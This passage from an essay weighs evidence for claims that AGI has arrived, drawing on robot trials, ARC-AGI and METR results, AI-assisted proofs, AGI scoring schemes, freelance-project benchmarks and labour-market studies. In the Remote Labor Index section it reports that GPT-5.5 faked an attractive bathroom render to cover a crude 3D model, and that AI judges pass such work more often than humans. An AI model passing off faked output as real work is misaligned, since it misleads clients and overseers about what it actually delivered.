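Dedicated robot models have improved too. In July, *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that DeepMind's robot model could control a humanoid's whole body but still lacked dexterity. That November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor meant to be more dexterous and reliable, which DeepMind tested on more than 200 real tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) lists some of the gains: closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0%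 to 93%, taking down a hanging cup from 29% to 75%, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

At two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2, built by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. One DeepMind model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, which was the figure that made the headlines.

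According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind described the trial as a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts it covered, how long it lasted or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts matters because, if the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. What counted as a success also matters. If the figure refers to single brackets and a container needs ten, the robot would fill only about two containers in three without a mistake.

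Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of generality, because the developers knew the task in advance and prepared the robot for it. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved performance. He added that performance dropped only slightly on the real line, which is useful evidence that the robot could transfer a skill from the laboratory to a factory, but only for that one skill.

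The same caution applies to most impressive robot videos. One roboticist listed household challenges for humanoids, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, and saw robots complete them within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he explains that a person steers the robot through each task hundreds of times and a model then learns from the recordings, which is also how Gato learned. A test of generality would have outsiders choose the tasks after training had finished, allow little or no practice, and count every attempt. The humanoid test by Artificial Analysis is closer to this than the Mercedes trial, although it uses a simulated robot.

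### Which of Gato's failures remain

Poor conversational ability no longer holds generalist agents back. When asked in one game what some egg-shaped objects were made of, SIMA 2 walked over to them, read the on-screen label and reported that they were plants containing carbon.

Only agents that have time to stop and think have overcome Gato's short memory. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in RoboColiseum, a simulated contest between language models, a robot run by GPT-6 Astra put a block in a box in all four arrangements when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two of the four without one. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Four arrangements are very few, but the repetition suggests that the robot failed for lack of memory. Agents that have to react quickly still have little memory.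 The SIMA Team limited SIMA 2's memory to keep it fast, as Gato's developers had done when it controlled a real robot.

The longer memory and the reasoning make the system slow. In one RoboColiseum experiment, the complete system took 32.5 minutes on average, and over 58 when the organisers stopped telling it how far its movements had missed their targets. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, names delay and unreliability as the main limits of robots run by language models, especially where a mistake could hurt somebody. It predicts that engineers will overcome both.

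Physical skill is still the weakest point. The four language models in RoboColiseum beat specialised robot models at following instructions and spatial judgement, but all four did worse than a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift. When told to use the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Gato could not have used such advice immediately, but the newer model still needed someone to give it. Blurred or partly blocked camera images lowered every model's score, so unfamiliar conditions remain a problem for language models as well as for the robot models that Fei and colleagues tested.

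These results also count against Brockman's "we're there" if AGI must include physical work, as it does under OpenAI's charter. In the month he spoke, GPT-6 Astra failed four out of five attempts at the tasks on XDOF's robots. Someone who defines AGI as intellectual work only can disregard those failures.

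## Tests on unfamiliar tasks and results that can be checked

A good test gives different scores to a broadly capable system and one trained for a single job. In a video of a robot painting a bridge or sorting brackets, the two would look much the same.

Suppose a broadly capable model has a 90% chance of passing an exam. If the questions and answers are on the web, a model that has only memorised them might have an 80% chance. A pass then raises the odds that a model is broadly capable rather than memorising by a factor of only 1.1 (0.9 divided by 0.8). If the questions are unpublished, the memorising model's chance might fall to 10%, and a pass would raise those odds ninefold.

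### What makes a test informative

New questions are not enough by themselves. A test that can separate progress from overstatement has five features:

- The tasks are new to the system.
- People have attempted the same tasks, which gives the score a human baseline.
- The test setup stays the same from one model to the next, so that a higher score can't come from better software around the model.
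- The tester announces beforehand what score would count as success.
- Somebody other than the claimant runs the test and marks it.

Alexander's image bet had an agreed threshold, but its five prompts were public for three years, so test questions or answers could have entered a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Contamination is hard to rule out for any published test, because developers train on much of the web and a paraphrase may help as much as an exact copy. A developer who has never seen the questions can also write thousands of similar ones and train on those. The model may then be good at that kind of question, but its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new kind.

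Even an uncontaminated test may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when validity is low, "a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading". On LIBERO, for example, robots could score above 90% while ignoring their instructions.

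Faulty tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade models' answers and found that some evaluations were broken and that models already scored near the maximum on some leading benchmarks. When most models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it is no longer useful for distinguishing good models from better ones.

### The ARC puzzles

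The ARC-AGI tests come closer to these standards than most. The researcher François Chollet devised the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs them. They consist of puzzles that people find easy, but the solver has to work out the rules of each one from scratch.

In one puzzle from the first edition, each example shows green lines on a black grid, some of which form closed loops. In its solution, the black cells inside the loops have turned yellow and nothing else has changed. The solver sees a few such pairs, without being told the rule, and then has to produce the correct solution for a new grid, cell by cell. The puzzles are designed so that knowing a lot of facts doesn't help.

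*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first ARC-AGI test needed a successor. A preview of o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had done remarkably well on the first test in late 2024. The second test kept the format but combined several rules in a single puzzle, and its designers included only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The released version of o3 scored 3% on the second test.

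| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| Late 2025 | NVARC, winner of that year's ARC Prize competition | 24.03% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software from the company Poetiq | 54% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, winner of the 2026 competition | 91.25% |

The scores for late 2025 and some of the costs come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 a puzzle, while Poetiq's system cost $30 because it repeatedly proposed, checked and revised solutions. The rows are only roughly comparable, since only the competition entries were tested on a separate private set of puzzles.

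The last row makes it harder to treat a high score as a sign of AGI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the competition's 85% threshold, which the organisers had fixed in advance, with open-source programs that can run offline. The teams built those programs to win this contest. If a contest entry can score 91%, a model can probably score that high without matching people across the whole range of intellectual work. The result still contradicts any prediction made in 2025 that AI would be unable to infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples.

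### A hundred per cent or seventy?

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. In one called ls20, the player moves a block through a maze towards a door marked with a symbol. The door opens only if a second symbol, shown in a corner of the screen, matches the first. Crossing certain tiles changes the second symbol, and every move uses some of a limited supply of energy. The player has to discover all of this, including the goal, by trial and error.

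*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the designers wanted to compare how efficiently people and machines learn, so the score depends on the number of moves as well as on finishing the levels. A system that finishes a level after many wasted moves gets little credit, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that a model solved 70% of the games.

At launch, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. Six months later the scores were very different:

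| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% | no score |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Both columns describe the same model with the same parameters, but the two setups differ in what they carry over between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries over only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the record when it gets long. Relying on its notes alone therefore lowers the model's score by roughly 30 points.

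Critics pointed to this gap. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) fairly summarizes their case in its title, where "harness" means the test setup. But the software ARC Prize describes only stores and condenses the model's own reasoning, and doesn't supply the rules of any game. Giving a much weaker model the same kind of memory would measure the software's contribution. If that model also scored near 100%, Constantin's title would be right.

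The standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same tools, and it is also the better one to compare with the results from March. The adapted score better shows what GPT-6 Astra can do when it is set up properly. Astra's adapted score of 99.9% cost about $19,000 to obtain, less than the $26,000 for its standard score of 62.7%. By either score, the improvement since March is very large.

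GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. This comes close to ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can "as *efficiently* as a human can", but it shows that efficiency in only one kind of game. The comparison counts only the moves made within a game and leaves out the enormous amount of training that came before, so it doesn't address Bach's complaint that models have to take in the whole internet first.

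There is also some risk of contamination. ARC Prize doesn't publish the "semi-private" test set, but a company's servers receive the tasks when its model takes the test. More importantly, the format has been public since before the launch, so developers have had time to train their models on similar games. By November, the games in ARC-AGI-3 were probably new to the models but of a familiar kind.

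ARC Prize found that Astra handled a new game by writing down its rules in a compact symbolic shorthand and planning with them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", since he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. Explicit symbols evidently help, so he has a point. But Astra devised the shorthand itself, and de Freitas had objected to built-in machinery for symbols, not to networks that learn to use them. Marcus also wrote that success on the test was not proof of AGI and that the key question was how robust the ability is outside the test.

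### METR's time horizons

ARC-AGI measures how well a model handles small, unfamiliar problems. METR, an evaluation group, measures the length of the ordinary technical tasks a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them automatically. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs the model on every task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that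 relates the length of a task to the chance of success:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success, $k$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the denominator is 2 and the chance is 50%.

A hypothetical model with a four-hour horizon and $k$ = 0.8 would have a 75% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 25% chance on a 16-hour task. Its chance of success would be 80% on a task of about 42 minutes, found by solving $(t/4)^{0.8} = 0.25$ for $t$ in hours. So a model with a four-hour horizon may reach even 80% reliability only on tasks of well under an hour.

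The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. Among tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two endpoints, 20 months apart, give a slightly slower rate:

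$$\log_2 27 \approx 4.75 \text{ doublings}, \qquad \frac{20 \text{ months}}{4.75} \approx 4.2 \text{ months per doubling}$$

At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have grown from one hour to about 47 hours. At the seven-month doubling time that METR originally measured for 2019 to 2025, it would have reached about seven hours. Growth has been much faster than the old trend, but the exact rate is uncertain because the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

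When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Most of the change in doubling time came from the choice of tasks and from random variation between runs.

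Estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in that revised set lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks, so it needed harder ones before it could measure a horizon of 27 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars.

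The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the latest figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

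Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of a model's time horizon represents the same amount of progress. In METR's data, tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a model's time horizon can rise from three minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it is much harder. This casts doubt on some of the early growth in time horizons, but less on growth since March 2025, which began above the two-to-30-minute range.

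A greater worry for claims about AGI is that METR's tasks are, as it cautions, much "cleaner" than most paid work. METR also cautions that horizons vary widely between fields. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

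METR's November report included tasks that call for judgement. One asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but that on coding and optimisation they usually matched or beat the skilled people tested. The gap between the two kinds of task is consistent with Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which found that the three measures on which progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

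### Problems that nobody had solved

An open mathematical problem has several features of a good test without anyone having to design it. The answer can't be in the training data because nobody knows it. Mathematicians' failed attempts to solve the problem, sometimes over more than a century, provide a human baseline. The problem statement defines success in advance, and other people can check the proof.

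In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved one such problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among *n* points on a flat surface, that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than *n*. The model proved that it can grow faster than he thought, by a fixed power of *n*, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

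The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is far more famous. It concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer, at an irregular rate, as numbers get larger. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many primes lie below any large number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the error in that estimate grows only slightly faster than the square root of *x*. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it.

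Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proof was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted it.

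A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. As Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about. A program could faultlessly prove a slightly different statement. People need to check only the statement and its definitions, which is a much smaller job than reading 17 million lines. Both the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, endorsed the result as a proof of the classical hypothesis.

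These proofs are about as strong as evidence of capability gets, because a proof checker rejects faulty reasoning that might convince the reader of an essay. They also refute the old objection that language models can only recombine what people have already worked out, unless "recombine" is defined so broadly that it also covers what mathematicians do.

Mathematical proofs are weak evidence of generality, though. Inferring broad ability from a great proof rests on experience with people, who can nearly always also plan a trip, learn a card game or work out why a colleague is upset if they can prove a great theorem. In the same month as the Riemann proof, when tested on XDOF's robots, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the best models available, failed more than half its attempts at tasks such as tying knots and spreading out T-shirts. Mathematics also suits the current way of training models, because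 the answers can be checked.

A single proof also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. A company can try its model on a thousand open problems and announce only the ten it solves. Those solutions are still valid, but someone deciding whether to rely on the model for another problem would want to know about the other 990. Critics' examples of failure have the same limitation, because they can also be reported selectively.

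The Riemann proof was also partly human work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays Alpöge's account that he steered the work, starting in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is hard to say how far either would have got alone. This matters for the claim that AGI has arrived because OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, and here an expert who had been drawn to the problem since his student days steered the work.

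### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

Choosing test problems in advance keeps failures from going unreported. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished, well-defined calculations of the kind that come up in research, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to about a day. The model works alone with the tools a physicist would have. The researchers kept problems that models could already solve. Some test designers discard such problems, which makes models look weaker than they are on ordinary work.

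GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Because the test had only 50 problems, the model's true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be as low as 89%, which would still be remarkable.

Several of the model's answers were originally marked wrong, but the researchers then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The bias Davis objects to, from retesting only the failures, is probably small here. For the model to gain a mark it didn't deserve, it and the physicist would have had to make errors that led to the same wrong answer, which is unlikely in a long calculation.

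*TheoPhysEval* marks only final answers, but a physicist also needs to know why an answer is right. *PHYRD* (2026) examines that reasoning with 63 problems in which a model derives a published result and 43 in which the theory's conditions have changed and the model has to work out what follows. The remaining failures on *PHYRD* involve the structure of the theory and missing arguments as well as algebra slips. *TheoPhysEval* also starts from well-defined problems, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide which calculation is worth doing. That decision is closer to the kind of judgement models did badly on in METR's tests.

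### Putting a number on AGI

Since no single skill is enough, some researchers have tried to score the whole range. The best-known attempt is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The researchers chose which abilities to include using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. They adapted human tests for ten broad abilities and gave each one 10% of the total, so a score of 100% means AGI.

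| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination never found in a healthy adult. Andreas said in 2022 that bigger models still lacked lifelong learning, and the zero for memory is a more precise version of that point. The scores are over a year old and predate Astra, so they can't show whether Brockman was right in September 2026.

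The total is harder to defend. Equal weights are simple, but the theory provides no basis for counting hearing as much as reasoning. Adding the scores also lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a system that could never remember anything new might still reach 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative that accounts for the balance between abilities. The choice of formula can greatly change the result. GPT-5's total would be zero under the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), or if it were graded by its weakest ability, in the spirit of the scheme by Morris and colleagues.

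*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with choosing abilities from an existing theory, which prevents anyone from dropping inconvenient ones after seeing a model's results. It adds that the breadth they measure is coverage of different domains, not the ability to cope with new conditions. The count of Gato's 604 tasks had the same limit. The paper also criticizes their definition for not making clear whether a model that performs well only when prompted should qualify. The definition also leaves out autonomous action.

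*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to research on human testing, which already has a definition of it. That definition is based on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This is why an hour of puzzles can partly predict how a person will do at things the puzzles don't cover. If an AI's abilities aren't correlated in the same way, as GPT-5's profile suggests, then its scores on human tests are much less informative about abilities the tests don't cover than about those they do, and even a score of 100% wouldn't show whether it could do a job.

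## What AI systems do in real work and the economy

OpenAI's charter sets the standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Researchers can test AI systems against it by giving them jobs that people have already been paid to do and comparing the results. The charter doesn't explain how to count "most". It could mean most tasks, most whole jobs, or the jobs that account for most wages, and a system might meet one of these standards but not another. So far the distinction has hardly mattered, because even in the best published result, an AI system succeeded on less than a sixth of whole freelance projects.

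### Freelance projects from start to finish

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. An agent here is a model that can operate software and take many steps by itself. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs the index with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models. The researchers started with 550 projects from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality.

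Each project includes the client's instructions, any files the client supplied and the freelancer's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average price was $632.60.

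Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems, because agents failed almost every project when the index began, and reviewers who rejected everything would have agreed every time.

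| System | Projects accepted | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 (mid-2026) | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (mid-2026) | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) | 15.8% | $150 |

Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. With that sample size, its true success rate on similar projects could plausibly be between 12% and 21%. An earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) notes that Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22.

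Better models probably don't account for the whole sixfold rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newer models had a much more generous test setup, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had three times the budget of Opus 4.8, though mainly because it costs more to run.

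Even so, the rise surprised one of the people running the test. In June, when the top score was 4.17%, Scale AI's Udari Madhushani Sehwag said in SUN MEDIA's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026) that she did not expect agents to improve quickly. Within a month, the top score was almost four times higher.

Fable 5 still failed about five in six projects. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of its work, including the ring, and judged that a client would reject all three. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures.

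An AI judge would not have reliably caught the fake bathroom, because that required opening and inspecting the 3D file, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software. When the center tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.3%. A company that uses AI to check AI's work could therefore greatly overestimate how much of it is usable.

### Why success on tasks doesn't finish a project

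OpenAI's own test of paid work, from the same month as the first index scores, gave a much more favourable result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experts compared the models' work with that of the professionals who supplied the tasks, who had 14 years' experience on average. The best models were approaching the professionals' quality. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gives the top result as up to 47%.

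The gap between 47% on one test and 2.5% on the other is probably mainly due to how much the model has to do. A GDPval task is one well-defined piece of work, while a freelance project may require a model to interpret a vague request, produce several kinds of file and make them consistent with one another. A lower human standard can't explain the gap, because both tests compare AI's work with a professional's.

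Suppose a project has ten parts, and the client rejects it if any part is wrong. If a model does each part correctly 69% of the time, and mistakes in different parts are unrelated, it completes about 2.4% of projects:

$$0.69^{10} \approx 0.024, \qquad 0.83^{10} \approx 0.16, \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If a model's success rate on each part of a project rises to 83%, it finishes about 16% of projects, and at 95% it finishes 60%. A model can therefore look competent long before it can finish a project, and then improve very quickly at finishing them.

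This can't be the whole explanation, because the Center for AI Safety did not find that long projects were harder for agents than short ones, even though long projects usually have more parts. METR's time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder, therefore don't fit this kind of work. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

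According to SUN MEDIA, the research blamed the low scores on AI systems' inability to complete work reliably from start to finish, not on poor quality. But Scale AI's analysis of failed projects found poor quality in 45.6% of them and incomplete work in 35.7%. Another 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% contradicted themselves, for example by changing a house's design between views. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some projects failed in several ways. Better planning alone would not fix quality problems such as childlike drawings.

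More recent models do well on longer professional tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Mercor sells AI companies the services of such professionals, but the score is plausible given the progress elsewhere. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected models to become more useful as they improved on this test, GDPval and the freelance index. They warned that even high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. Employees often have to work out what the task is.

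Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That score is the share of marking criteria they met, so it does not show that they finished two-thirds of the tasks well enough to use.

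OpenAI had claimed in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model handled "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Epoch's results contradict this if "unmatched" meant by people, but not if it meant by other models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next versions of both leading models also fell short of the standard Epoch sets for employees. Eleven tasks at one small research group are a tiny sample of the economy, but the results are the most direct evidence about the model that prompted Brockman to say "we're there", and they count against his claim.

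### Do programmers work faster with AI?

The charter's test is whether AI can replace people's work, but most workers still use it as a tool. It should be especially useful for programming, since models are strongest at code. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial, the standard way to separate the effect of a tool from differences between the people who choose to use it. According to the design quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

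Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. This error makes it hard to trust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. Its participants knew their code extremely well, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

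METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so METR says it can't trust the result (METR, 2026). If AI made half of all developers 40% faster and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 20%, but if everyone in the first half refused to join, the experiment would measure no gain. METR therefore thinks its estimate probably understates the benefit.

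*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) calculated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Some online posts presented an 18% boost as METR's new finding. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects that METR drew no such conclusion, because it considered the data too compromised.

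The developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, but this evidence is weaker because developers in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down. METR's measured results are therefore compatible with anything from a small to a large gain from the tools of late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

### When using AI pays

Faster programming doesn't necessarily make a company much more productive. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a product, and AI halves that time, the whole process becomes only 15% shorter. The other 70% goes on deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. A company may lose some of the gain if its reviewers have to check much more code.

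The freelance index allows a rough estimate of returns from replacing people altogether. If a client gave Fable 5 every project and each attempt used the full $150, the cost of each acceptable result would be

$$\frac{\$150}{0.158} \approx \$949,$$

which is well above the freelancers' average price of $632.60. The client would also have to pay somebody to find the one good result in six. The real cost was lower, since many attempts stayed under the limit. Ignoring the cost of checking, the agent would break even at about $100 an attempt, assuming that the projects it completed were of average value.

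A client who knew which projects to give an AI system could do much better. Early successes on the index were concentrated in sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. A business that needs a lot of this work could save money by using AI now, but one that needs architectural drawings would waste money on it. Some companies can therefore see large gains while others get disappointing returns, and neither group's experience is a good measure of how general the technology is.

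Executives' expectations are even weaker evidence. SUN MEDIA cites a Salesforce survey in which 89% of 200 human resources chiefs expected AI agents to help them reassign staff. Salesforce sells AI agents, and the respondents were making predictions rather than reporting results.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work, and clients may simply be attempting bigger projects when they ask for AI. But clients were still paying people for work on Upwork, the marketplace that supplied the index's projects.

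### Young workers and missing jobs

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide loss of jobs due to AI in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. One might expect such a loss if AI were already doing most economically valuable work better than people. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

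The 19% does not mean that nearly a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11%, while in the less exposed ones it grew by about 10%:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth elsewhere. Employers also mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing the ones they had.

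Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate knows. Employment rose among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. This fits the project tests, in which models do well on defined tasks but badly at combining them into a whole job.

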